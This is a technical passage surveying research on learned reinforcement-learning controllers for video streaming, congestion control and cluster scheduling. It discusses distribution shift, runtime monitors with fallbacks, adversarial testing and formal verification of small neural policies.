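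A trained agent can do worse than chance because it can make the same mistake every time, whereas random choices vary. Suppose an agent has learned on a fast network to request 4.3 Mbps, and it keeps doing so on a steady 1 Mbps connection. Each 4-second chunk takes 17.2 seconds to arrive, so the video stalls for 13.2 seconds and the QoE is about −52 per chunk. If the agent instead chose randomly among Pensieve's six bitrates, it would request 1.9 Mbps on average, and the video would stall for about 3.5 seconds per chunk. The QoE would be about −15 per chunk, even with the penalty for constantly switching bitrates.

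The 30 pairs are harsher than most real changes. Only two of them, Norway to Belgium and Belgium to Norway, involve two real networks. In the synthetic datasets, throughput at one moment doesn't help predict throughput at the next, whereas a real connection that is slow now will probably still be slow in a few seconds. The results show how badly Pensieve can fail, but not how often it would fail on a working service.

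### Three warning signals

Rotman and colleagues then added runtime monitors to Pensieve. Each monitor computes a warning signal before every chunk and switches to the buffer-based rule if the signal persists.

The simplest signal is an unfamiliar input. The monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten most recent throughput measurements. It feeds successive pairs of these numbers (5 for the real datasets and 30 for the synthetic ones) to a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around most of the training samples and flags any new sample outside it. Three flags in a row trigger the switch.

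Another monitor measures disagreement among agents. Rotman and colleagues trained five Pensieve agents on the same data with different random starting values. For each chunk, the monitor drops the two agents whose outputs are furthest from the average. It then adds up how far the other three are from their own average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With only two bitrates, for example, the disagreement is 0 if all three agents choose the higher one with probability 0.9, and about 0.74 if their probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

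The remaining monitor applies the same idea to value estimates. It uses a single Pensieve agent but five networks, each trained to predict the total reward the agent will earn from a given state. If the predictions differ widely, the state is probably unlike those in training.

For both kinds of disagreement, the monitor computes the variance of the signal over the last five chunks and switches when the variance exceeds a threshold several times in a row. Constant disagreement therefore never triggers a switch, however large it is, because its variance is zero.

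All three monitors make decisions in 4 milliseconds or less, so they don't delay the video. The support vector machine trains in less than eight seconds, while each extra agent takes about eight hours to train and each value network about four.

Waiting for repeated alarms avoids reacting to a single odd measurement, but it delays the switch. If the detector of unfamiliar inputs waits for full windows, it needs 14 chunks to form its first sample on a real network and two more to raise three flags in a row. That takes about a minute of video at the start of a session, or over two and a half minutes with the longer window. On a network where Pensieve stalls at every chunk, the viewer may well have left by then.

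### Why disagreement among policies failed

The monitors can be compared fairly only if they are equally cautious. A monitor that always switched to the buffer-based rule would never do worse than that rule, but it would lose any benefit from Pensieve. Rotman and colleagues therefore set the thresholds so that all three monitored versions achieved the same QoE when training and test data matched.

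On the 30 mismatched pairs, all three monitors improved on plain Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. The monitor based on disagreement among policies did much worse than the other two. Its lowest score was far below theirs, and its average was still worse than random choice.

This is probably because a task can have several good policies, as Rotman and colleagues conjecture. With 12 seconds in the buffer, one agent may keep the bitrate steady to avoid switching, while another raises it for a better picture. Both may earn about the same total reward. The agents then disagree often even on familiar networks, so the monitor needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, which makes it miss real shifts. Value estimates don't have this problem, because all five neural networks predict the same quantity for the same agent and should agree where they have enough data.

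The other two monitors had about the same median but differed at the extremes. The detector of unfamiliar inputs had the better worst case and average. It switches to the buffer-based rule whenever the network looks new, so its results stay close to that rule's, even on new networks where Pensieve would have done well. The value monitor keeps Pensieve running on those networks as long as the value estimates agree, and it had the better best case. But five neural networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong value, leaving a bad policy in control.

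A service that mainly wants to avoid terrible sessions should prefer the detector of unfamiliar inputs, which also takes by far the least computation to train. But the evidence for this ranking is thin. It comes from a single video and mostly synthetic networks, and Rotman and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

### What the safety net costs

A monitor reduces performance even when nothing has shifted, because ordinary variation sometimes triggers it. On the six matched pairs, the monitored versions did better than the buffer-based rule but worse than plain Pensieve. Rotman and colleagues show this loss only in a chart and leave the effect of different thresholds to later research.

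The best threshold depends on how common shifts are. Suppose that, per video, Pensieve earns 1 point more than the buffer-based rule on familiar networks and 10 points less on unfamiliar ones. A lenient monitor switches needlessly on 10% of familiar videos and misses 20% of unfamiliar ones. A strict monitor switches needlessly on 40% and misses only 5%. If p is the share of videos on unfamiliar networks, f the rate of needless switches and m the rate of misses, the average gain over always using the buffer-based rule is

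(1 − p)(1 − f) − 10pm,

assuming that the monitor decides at the start of each video.

| Unfamiliar networks | No monitor | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 20% | −1.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

When no networks are unfamiliar, the monitor only lowers quality. When 5% are unfamiliar, the lenient monitor is best, and at 20% the strict one is slightly better. Engineers rarely know this share in advance, so they have to guess it when choosing a threshold.

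The calculation also assumes that Pensieve beats the buffer-based rule on familiar networks. It did in Rotman and colleagues' emulated tests, but it had no clear advantage overall with real viewers on Puffer. If the learned policy is no better than the fallback even in normal conditions, the service would do at least as well by using the fallback for everyone.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer agents still lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar networks. *ReForge* (2026) compares five bitrate policies, three of which are learned agents (Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE), on families of network traces. A learned agent was best on all five families that resembled the training data, but on only one of four other families, Norwegian 3G. The three agents were almost tied on familiar traces, so their ordinary test scores did not indicate which would do best on unfamiliar ones.

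These results make switching between learned and conventional policies attractive. *ReForge* also calculates how well perfect switching would perform, by choosing the best policy for each set of conditions in hindsight. Perfect switching beats any single policy but falls short of the best possible sequence of bitrates, so it could not make up for weaknesses that all the policies share.

Video-call software must also estimate how much data the network can carry, but a call cannot build up a long buffer to cover mistakes. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RBWE, an agent that learns from previously collected data instead of by trial and error on live calls. Its designers claim that combining a group of value networks with a fallback mechanism keeps the estimates stable and reliable in real-world deployment. A randomised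 comparison on live calls, like Puffer's for television, would be the natural way to test that claim.

Broader research on detecting shift in RL agents suggests that complicated signals don't always help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a detector that compares how likely each change of state is forwards and backwards in time. The comparison brought no benefit, and a version that used only the forward likelihood raised alarms sooner and did better on one of the main measures of accuracy. The paper also warns that operators can learn to ignore a detector that raises false alarms, and that researchers may tune new detectors to the anomalies in public test sets. The first danger is smaller in streaming, because the switch is automatic and a false alarm only lowers the quality of one video.

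The clearest recent figures on the threshold trade-off come from power grids. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a monitor hands control from an RL agent to a conventional optimiser when the agent's uncertainty is high. At a cautious setting, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the agent's excess cost from violated operating limits in critical states. At a more lenient setting, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Handing over 61.5% of episodes at random would remove only about 61.5% of the excess on average, so the uncertainty signal is useful, but even the lenient setting left the agent in control of only 38.5% of episodes.

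None of these figures from 2025 and 2026 come from live viewers or callers. Testing a monitor live would take a lot of data, because the monitor matters most in the few sessions where the network is unfamiliar. If those sessions made up 5% of viewing and their stalls varied as much as stalls on Puffer generally, even 20 years of video per algorithm would not be enough to detect a 20% reduction in stalls during them. Puffer's main trial collected 13.1 years across all five algorithms, so only a much larger service could run such a test.

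## Congestion control: proving properties of a sending-rate policy

Testing for rare failures on a live system can require years of data. Formal verification requires no such data because it covers every input in a stated range at once, but it works only on small neural networks. Some learned policies for congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, are small enough to verify. Researchers have proved some properties of these policies and found counterexamples to others. They used simulators and emulated networks running real networking software, not production traffic.

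### What a sender has to infer

Data crosses the internet in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. If packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the link drops the excess. Sending too slowly wastes capacity. A sender usually cannot directly observe the link's capacity or the other senders, so it has to infer both from the acknowledgements.

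CUBIC, the default algorithm in Linux, treats any lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts its rate sharply. This is the wrong response when packets are lost for other reasons, such as a phone moving between base stations. Jay, Rotman and colleagues show in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2019) that CUBIC leaves capacity unused on a link that drops 1% of packets at random. They argue that a learned policy can tell the two kinds of loss apart, because slowing down lowers the loss rate only when congestion is the cause.

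### Aurora sets a rate from ratios

Aurora, the agent that Jay and colleagues built, is a full reinforcement-learning agent. It divides time into short intervals and chooses a new sending rate at the start of each. Its neural network receives three numbers for each of several recent intervals:

- the delay ratio, which is the average delay divided by the lowest average delay so far
- the delay gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling
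- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

The network returns a number a, which changes the sending rate x:

new x = x(1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0, and x / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0.

An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, so a sender that returned 1 every time would take about 28 intervals to double its rate. The reward for each interval is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss,

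with throughput in packets per second, delay in seconds and loss as a fraction. Suppose a link carries 200 packets a second with a delay of 0.1 seconds. Sending at exactly that rate earns 2,000 − 100 = 1,900. Sending twice as fast fills the queue and loses half the packets, so if the delay rises to 0.5 seconds, the reward is 2,000 − 500 − 1,000 = 500.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with a single sender on links of constant capacity. They then tested it on an emulated network that carried real packets, varying one property of the link at a time.

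| Link property | Training range | Test range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps | Nearly full use of the link throughout |
| Delay | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms | Poor at 1 ms |
| Queue size | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets | Throughput similar to PCC-Vivace's |
| Random loss | 0–5% | 0–8% | Near-full throughput at higher loss than CUBIC or PCC-Vivace |

(PCC-Vivace adjusts its sending rate by learning online, without prior training.) These results are good, and better than Pensieve's on unfamiliar networks. The choice of inputs probably explains much of the difference. A delay ratio of 1.5 means the same thing on a slow link as on one twenty times faster, so an unfamiliar link capacity doesn't necessarily produce unfamiliar inputs.

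The same choice may explain the failure at 1 ms. Jay and colleagues attribute the failure to packet processing in the emulator, which adds about 1 ms of noise that the simulator lacked. An extra millisecond raises the delay ratio from 1 to only 1.02 on a 50 ms link, but to 2 on a 1 ms link, which looks like severe congestion.

Aurora had the link to itself in all these tests. Jay and colleagues warn that it may treat other senders unfairly, and that an agent trained alongside ordinary TCP senders might learn to cause packet loss to make them back off. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) trained just two Aurora senders together in a simulator, and their rates never settled. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried adding a constraint to Aurora's training to stop it from continually raising its rate in ways that hurt other senders. Research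 continues with *Fair-Aurora* (2026), which compares fairness strategies for several flows.

### Orca adjusts a classical algorithm

Orca keeps CUBIC and adds a reinforcement-learning agent on top. CUBIC controls the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in flight without an acknowledgement. At regular intervals the agent looks at recent delay, throughput and loss, and rescales the window:

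new window = 2²ᵃ × CUBIC's window, with a between −1 and 1.

If CUBIC proposes 100 packets, the agent can choose anything from 25 to 400, and a = 0 leaves CUBIC's proposal alone.

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) found that Orca can fail badly, although it might seem safer than Aurora because it relies mostly on a well-understood algorithm. They tested Orca, which had been trained on links of constant capacity, on emulated links whose capacity changed often. On one link, they added random errors of at most 5% to the delay that Orca measured. Orca then kept its window small even when the measured delay was low, and left much of the link unused. On another link, it did the same with no added errors, and the agent repeatedly cut the window to below 50 packets when CUBIC proposed more than 100. Across their tests, errors of up to 5% lowered Orca's use of the link by as much as 18%.

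Both failures are silent because data still arrives, only more slowly. The learned agent made the final decision at every adjustment, so CUBIC did not serve as a fallback.

### Searching for bad conditions

Yang and colleagues built their test links by hand. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, proposed searching automatically for conditions in which a protocol does badly although good performance is possible. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to the real networking code in the Linux kernel.

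The search program, called the adversary, can act like a reinforcement-learning agent, observing the protocol and choosing the network's next capacity and delay. It can also generate a complete trace of network conditions in advance, run the protocol on it, and use the resulting score to look for a trace on which the protocol performs worse. AdvNet's best method of this second kind was a genetic algorithm. The user limits the range of capacity, delay and queue size in the traces.

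AdvNet rewards its adversary for the gap in throughput between a reference and the protocol under test. An adversary rewarded only for low throughput would learn to set the link's capacity as low as the limits allow, which would be useless because every protocol is slow on such a link. Suppose the tested protocol gets 0.9 Mbps on a slow link where the reference gets 0.95, and 4 Mbps on a changing link where the reference gets 11. The gaps are 0.05 and 7 Mbps, so the adversary learns to produce the changing link, even though the tested protocol is faster there.

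If the reference is the link's true capacity, the adversary can score well by raising capacity without warning, even though no sender could use the extra capacity at once. Using another protocol's measured throughput as the reference avoids this problem, because that protocol has achieved it, but the search will then overlook conditions in which both protocols do badly.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 protocol implementations in the Linux kernel. In two sets of tests that compared 17 of them pair by pair, AdvNet found adversarial conditions in 448 of 544 cases. One search found links on which version 1 of Google's BBR was more than five times as fast as version 3. Another exposed a rare kernel bug that makes a sender stop transmitting until a timer runs out. The protocols were not reinforcement-learning agents, so the results are not direct evidence about Aurora or Orca. But they show that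 widely used protocols also fail silently, so a learned policy's failures should be judged against theirs.

A search that finds nothing may simply have looked in the wrong places. Ruling out a failure requires a proof.

### A proof by hand

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The most convenient function for proofs is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

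Take a toy sender with one ReLU unit. Its input x is the delay ratio, and its output y raises the sending rate if positive and lowers it if negative:

h = max(0, x − 1.2), and y = 0.5 − 2h.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the sender lowers its rate whenever x is between 1.5 and 3. A solver searches for a counterexample, an x in that range with y ≥ 0, in both states of the unit.

- If the unit is off, x is at most 1.2. This contradicts x ≥ 1.5.
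- If the unit is on, y = 0.5 − 2(x − 1.2) = 2.9 − 2x. For y to be at least 0, x must be at most 1.45, which also contradicts x ≥ 1.5.

There are no other cases, so the property holds for every value in the range. If the engineer starts the range at 1.4, the second case has solutions between 1.4 and 1.45, and the solver returns one of them, such as x = 1.4 with y = 0.1, as a counterexample. Ten random tests between 1.4 and 3 would all miss that interval about 73% of the time.

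Aurora's neural network has 48 units, each of which can be on or off, giving up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, for instance by showing that a unit is never on for inputs in the stated range. In the worst case, though, the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Proofs over several steps

Many useful properties concern a sequence of decisions. An engineer might accept that the toy sender reacts late, as long as it lowers its rate at least once in any two steps that start with x between 1.4 and 3.

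To check this, the solver uses two copies of the network, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂, and a rule for how the link responds. Suppose the delay ratio rises by at least 0.1 whenever the sender doesn't lower its rate. A violation requires y₁ ≥ 0, so x₁ is at most 1.45. Under the rule, x₂ is then at least 1.5, so y₂ is at most −0.1. The sender therefore lowers its rate in the second step, which proves the property.

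The proof fails if the rule is wrong. For example, if another sender leaves the link after the first step, the delay may not rise. Then x₂ could also be 1.4, and the toy sender would raise its rate twice.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, automate this method in a tool called whiRL. The user supplies the trained network, the permitted inputs, the property, the rule for moving from one step to the next and the number of steps, k. whiRL joins k copies of the network and passes the result to a solver. (An earlier workshop paper, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, handled only the shortest sequences.)

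For Aurora, the rule shifts the history of measurements by one place and adds a new measurement, but it barely constrains how the link behaves. It therefore allows sequences that no real link would produce. Proofs remain valid, because a property that holds for every allowed sequence also holds for the real ones. A counterexample, however, may be a sequence that could not occur on a real link.

Some properties require that a good event, such as a rise in the sending rate, eventually happens. To find a violation, whiRL searches for a loop of up to k steps in which the event never happens, since the agent could repeat the loop forever.

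### What whiRL proved and disproved

Eliyahu and colleagues checked ten properties of three agents: Aurora, the video agent Pensieve, and DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to shared machines. For Aurora, "excellent" conditions mean almost no queueing delay and no loss, and "heavy loss" means that at least half the packets are lost while delay stays low.

| Agent | Required behaviour | Result |
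|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: does not keep the same rate forever | No violation for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lowers its rate at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | No violation for k up to 8 |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: does not stay at the lowest bitrate for the whole video | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
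| Pensieve | Slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer: eventually picks the lowest bitrate | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs waiting: starts one | Unclear |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job waiting: starts it | Unclear |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five small jobs waiting: waits | Violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five large jobs waiting: waits | Violated at k = 1 |

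The two results are unclear because the paper is inconsistent. It reports one of these properties as proved and the other as violated, but for the proved property it gives the number of the half-free case and the description of the large job.

Aurora's failure under excellent conditions is the most worrying. In the counterexample, the agent keeps lowering its rate on a link with no delay or loss until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. An idle link looks excellent, so the measurements would not push the agent out of this state. But the counterexample also requires the measurements to repeat in an exact pattern, which noise on a real link might disrupt. Testing it on an emulated link would help show how serious the failure is.

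The DeepRM violations matter less if ordinary code rejects a job that doesn't fit. Eliyahu and colleagues note that some of these systems already have such checks around the neural network, but whiRL did not model them.

whiRL analysed modified versions of the agents. Aurora's original units use a smooth activation function that the solver cannot handle, so whiRL used a version retrained with ReLU units, which earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM normally sample actions from learned probabilities, but the analysed versions always take the most probable action. A proof about a modified agent does not carry over to the original, even if their average rewards are similar.

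More training did not remove the violations. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the checks after each of Aurora's seven training episodes. The two properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the other two never held. The researchers suspect that the reward penalises some mistakes so heavily that the agent quickly learns to avoid them, but gives too little incentive to avoid others. Pensieve's reward, for example, penalises stalls much more than it rewards using a fast network. If they are right, engineers need to change the reward rather than train the agent for longer.

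### Canopy rewards what it can prove

A solver's yes or no is a poor training signal, because an agent that almost satisfies a property gets the same answer as one that is far from satisfying it. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how close the agent is to satisfying the property. They called their framework C3 in 2024 and later renamed it *Canopy*. They applied it to Orca with two properties, training a separate agent for each.

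The performance property forbids the agent from enlarging the window when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their scale, and from shrinking it when they have all been in the bottom quarter. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

Canopy checks a property by passing a range of delays through the neural network at once. Each layer turns a range of inputs into a range of outputs that contains every possible result. If the final range lies within the permitted values, Canopy has a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds for every delay in the starting range.

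This is much faster than checking every combination of units, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units each output x unchanged, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two units as unrelated and reports a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into five equal slices narrows the reported range to between −0.2 and 0.2. Canopy uses five slices in training and 50 in evaluation. Because the ranges can still be too wide, a missing certificate doesn't prove that the agent breaks the property.

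During training, the agent earns a bonus equal to the share of the output range that the property permits. If the window must not shrink and its possible change runs from −10 to 30 packets, the bonus is 30/40, or 0.75. The total reward is three quarters Orca's usual reward and one quarter this bonus. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca without the bonus, its usual reward rose but its score on the property fell, so ordinary training was making the agent harder to certify.

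They evaluated both versions on 22 emulated links, 18 with artificial capacity changes and four based on recordings of real networks. The table gives the share of steps at which all 50 slices passed.

| Property | Canopy | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Does not enlarge the window at high delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times lower |
| Does not shrink the window at low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times lower |
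| Robust to 5% error in delay | 44–70% | under 5% |

This is a large improvement, but a third or more of the steps typically had no full certificate. Each certificate also covers only changes in delay, because Canopy keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at their measured values. It applies to one moment on one link, so the next step needs a new certificate.

Canopy also performed better than Orca in measurements. With errors of up to 5% in the delay, the robust version's use of the link fell by at most 2%, compared with up to 18% for Orca. The version trained for performance cut the 95th percentile of queueing delay by 7–38% on links with small queues and by 29–78% on links with large ones. On the small queues, which were half the size of those in training and which Orca handled poorly, Canopy lost 18–30% fewer packets and used slightly more of the link.

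On links with large queues and highly variable capacity, Canopy used 7.5% less of the link than Orca. It waits for the queue to drain before speeding up, so it misses some of the new capacity. Making the bonus half of the total reward cut delays by another 32% but lowered use of the link by 8.2%. Training was also almost five times slower, at 6.2 rounds a second instead of 29.6. The lower delay is probably worth the lost capacity for video calls, but it may not be for large file transfers.

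Engineers could enforce the performance property without a proof. For example, a few lines of code could block every increase in the window while delay is high, which would satisfy that part of the property at every step instead of at half to two thirds of them. Training with the bonus may still be useful, because the agent learns to plan around the restriction. The case for Canopy is stronger for the robustness property, because no simple limit on the window can guarantee it.

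### How far a proof reaches

whiRL's results for Aurora apply to narrow ranges of inputs. "Low delay" means a delay ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, so on a 50 ms link the delay may rise by at most half a millisecond. The processing noise in Jay and colleagues' emulator was about twice that, which could be enough to take the link outside the range. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of limits was fairly ad hoc. Wider limits would make a proof more useful but also harder to obtain, and more likely to fail.

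The number of steps also limits what whiRL can verify. To check that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss, whiRL took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps it timed out after 24 hours, so a harmful loop of that length could exist.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes whiRL 2.0, which can prove properties beyond a fixed number of steps. One of its methods, k-induction, first shows that nothing bad happens in the first k steps. It then shows that k good steps in a row are always followed by another good one, wherever the sequence starts. Together these rule out a bad step at any time. The second part is often hard to prove because it must also cover starting points that the agent would never reach. Canopy doesn't support properties over several steps. Yang and colleagues explain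 that verifying them would need a model of how the network responds, which usually requires strong assumptions.

A proof also can't show that the property itself is right, so an agent could have a valid certificate for behaviour that most network engineers would call a mistake. For example, on a link with a very small queue, delay can stay low while half the packets are lost. whiRL's property requires Aurora to slow down in this situation. Canopy's property forbids the agent from shrinking its window if the delay is in the bottom quarter of its scale, even when loss is this high.

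Satisfying a property also does not guarantee good performance. An agent that eventually raises its rate on an empty link may do so far too slowly. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) uses verification to address the broader question of how well a policy will generalise, and one of its test cases is Aurora under much heavier packet loss than in training. Engineers still need runtime checks for assumptions about the link that no proof can settle in advance.

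Network size limits these methods to a few kinds of agent. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit for solvers at tens of thousands of units when checking a single decision, and each further step adds another copy of the network. They list 20 units for DeepRM, 48 for Aurora, 384 for Pensieve and about 1,500 for Neo, the query optimizer. Checking Neo on a query with 16 joins would take at least 16 copies of its network, or about 24,000 units. The real number would be much higher, because Neo runs its network on every candidate it considers at each step.

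## Schedulers and load balancers under changing workloads

A cluster scheduler decides which waiting job runs next and on how many machines. A learned scheduler is hard to verify because, like Neo, it runs its neural network many times for each decision, so the evidence on schedulers comes from tests. Some researchers let the agent keep learning after release so it can adjust when the workload changes.

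### How Decima schedules jobs

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a full reinforcement-learning agent for clusters that run Spark. A Spark job consists of stages, such as reading two tables and then joining them, and a stage can start only when the stages it depends on have finished. Each stage splits into tasks, which worker programs called executors run. Adding executors speeds up a job only up to a point, which depends on the query and the amount of data. On 100 GB of data, one query kept getting faster until 40 tasks ran in parallel, while another gained little beyond 20. On 2 GB, the first query needed no more than ten parallel tasks.

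Decima makes a decision when a job arrives, when a stage finishes, or when a stage has no more tasks to assign. It observes which executors are free and, for each stage, the number of tasks left, their average duration and the executors working on it. A graph neural network combines each stage's data with data from the later stages that depend on it, so Decima can detect when a short stage is holding up a lot of work. It then chooses a stage to run and a limit on the number of executors for that stage's job.

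After each action, the agent receives the reward

r = −(seconds since the last action) × (number of unfinished jobs).

Suppose one job needs the whole cluster for 10 seconds and another needs it for 100. If the short job goes first, two jobs are unfinished for 10 seconds and one for the next 100, so the total penalty is 120. If the long job goes first, the penalty is 210. Each total is the sum of the two jobs' completion times, so a higher reward means a lower average completion time.

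Decima trains in a simulator. When jobs shared a cluster, the simulated job times were within 9% of real ones on average. This accuracy depended on modeling details such as the two or three seconds Spark takes to start an executor for a new job. Mao and colleagues warn that if the simulator left out this delay, the agent would learn to move executors between jobs too often.

In controlled tests on a real 25-machine cluster, Decima's average job completion time was 21% lower than the best hand-written rule's when 20 jobs arrived together, and 29% lower when jobs arrived continuously. In simulations based on job records from Alibaba, Decima beat the best rule by 32%.

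### When jobs arrive faster than in training

Mao and colleagues also trained agents on different job arrival rates and tested them all with a job arriving every 45 seconds on average. The paper does not specify whether this comparison ran on the cluster or in the simulator.

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Best hand-written rule | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained at 45 s between jobs | 65.4 s |
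| Decima, trained at 75 s between jobs | 104.8 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix of rates | 82.3 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix and told the current rate | 76.6 s |

The agent trained on a job every 75 seconds took 60% longer than the agent trained at the right rate and 15% longer than the hand-written rule. The shift is not extreme. A job every 45 seconds keeps the cluster about 85% busy, so a job every 75 seconds would keep it about 50% busy. A service that doubles its customers could go through such a change within a year.

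Training Decima on a mix of rates restored its advantage over the rule, but even with the current rate as an input, it was 17% slower than the specialist. The result supports broad training. However, the mix ranged from 42 to 75 seconds, which included the test condition, so the result doesn't show how Decima would perform at a rate outside that range.

The pattern of arrivals matters as well as the rate. Agents trained only on batches of jobs learned to put off the large ones, which is the right strategy when no more jobs are coming. In simulations with continuous arrivals at high load, there was always another small job to run first, so the large jobs waited indefinitely. Above 65% load, these agents did worse than the hand-written rule. This starvation is easy to miss because the cluster stays busy and jobs keep finishing.

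The same behavior appeared when training episodes ended at a predictable time, because the agent could avoid the penalty for a large job by delaying it past the end of the episode. Mao and colleagues fixed this by ending episodes at random times.

Changes in scale did much less harm. In simulation, an agent trained with one fifteenth as many jobs had an average completion time of 3,540 seconds, against 3,290 for one trained at full scale. An agent trained with a tenth of the executors averaged 630 seconds, against 610. The paper's text describes both changes as reductions, but the times are about 8% and 3% longer. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Decima's design probably helps, because it applies the same small networks to each stage however many stages there are.

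Mao and colleagues acknowledge that more drastic changes could occur and suggest adjusting the policy while it runs. They note that this is difficult because reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, and the workload may change again before the agent has enough.

### Why learning on a live system is dangerous

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), including two members of the Decima team, study this idea in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*. They simulate a load balancer that sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should, as can happen when a server pauses to clean up its memory. If a request hasn't finished by a certain timeout, the load balancer "hedges" by sending a copy to another server and using whichever answer arrives first. Every half second, the agent picks one of six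 timeouts from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or no hedging. Its reward is the negative of the 95th percentile of response times, so it learns to shorten the slowest responses.

Suppose requests normally take 10 ms, slow ones take 100 ms, and the servers are idle. Without hedging, the 95th-percentile latency is 100 ms. With a 30 ms timeout, a slow request gets a copy that usually finishes 10 ms later, so the 95th percentile falls to 40 ms. A 3 ms timeout would reduce it to 13 ms, but every request would then get a copy. If the original and the copy both run to the end, the work doubles, and servers that were more than half busy can't keep up.

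An agent that explores will sometimes try a very short timeout at a busy moment, which makes the queues grow. Once every request waits more than 300 ms, every timeout the agent can choose causes every request to be copied. The queues can then drain only if the agent turns hedging off, and it has to learn this while the growing queues put it in states it has never seen. In some of the simulations it never learned this, and the queues grew past tens of thousands of requests.

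Training in advance avoids these accidents but leaves the agent exposed to distribution shift. In a workshop version of the study, *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), the researchers trained an agent on the traffic of one web service and tested it on others. Its 95th-percentile latency was 188% higher on one workload and 38% higher on another than that of agents trained for those workloads.

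Continued learning also causes catastrophic forgetting, which is a risk for retrained query optimizers too. The study's main algorithm updates its neural network using only the latest experience, which it then discards. During a long period of one workload, each update improves the network for that workload without preserving the settings that suited another. When the earlier workload returned, the agent had to relearn it.

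A third problem is that a trained agent has largely stopped exploring. Its choices are nearly random at first and become steadily less so during training, so by the time it performs well, it rarely tries the actions a new workload might require. Hamadanian and colleagues found that trying to solve this by keeping a little randomness forever led to poor policies and was hard to tune.

### Four parts that work together

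Hamadanian and colleagues propose a design with four parts:

- A change detector measures how often requests arrive and how much work they need, and uses these to classify the current workload.
- Triggered exploration makes the agent experiment for a fixed period the first time each kind of workload appears, and not again.
- Separate experts, one neural network for each kind of workload, retain what the agent has learned. Only the expert for the current workload acts and learns, so the others don't change.
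- A safety monitor turns hedging off when any queue exceeds 50 requests. The agent regains control once every queue is below three.

The safety monitor is a runtime monitor with a fallback, like those tested on Pensieve, but it checks the queues instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. It therefore needs no training data and responds to a dangerously long queue whatever the cause. The gap between 50 and three keeps it from switching rapidly between the agent and the fallback. However, the monitor guards only against long queues, so it would not react to an agent that never hedges, which keeps queues short but leaves slow requests slow.

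The experiments used recorded traffic from a large web company but simulated the servers and their slowdowns. The researchers first switched between three workloads on a schedule, then used traffic that varied naturally.

Removing the safety monitor had the largest effect. Without it, response times during exploration could be ten times as long as the worst with it, and in some runs the agent never learned at all. When the agent had only one period of exploration, at the start, it failed to learn good policies for workloads that appeared later.

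Separate experts did much better than a single network when each workload lasted about as long as an agent needs to train, even if the single network received the arrival rate and request sizes as inputs. When workloads changed a thousand times faster, a single network with those inputs did just as well, because it kept seeing all three workloads during training. An operator probably needs separate experts if traffic changes with the seasons, but may not if it changes every few minutes.

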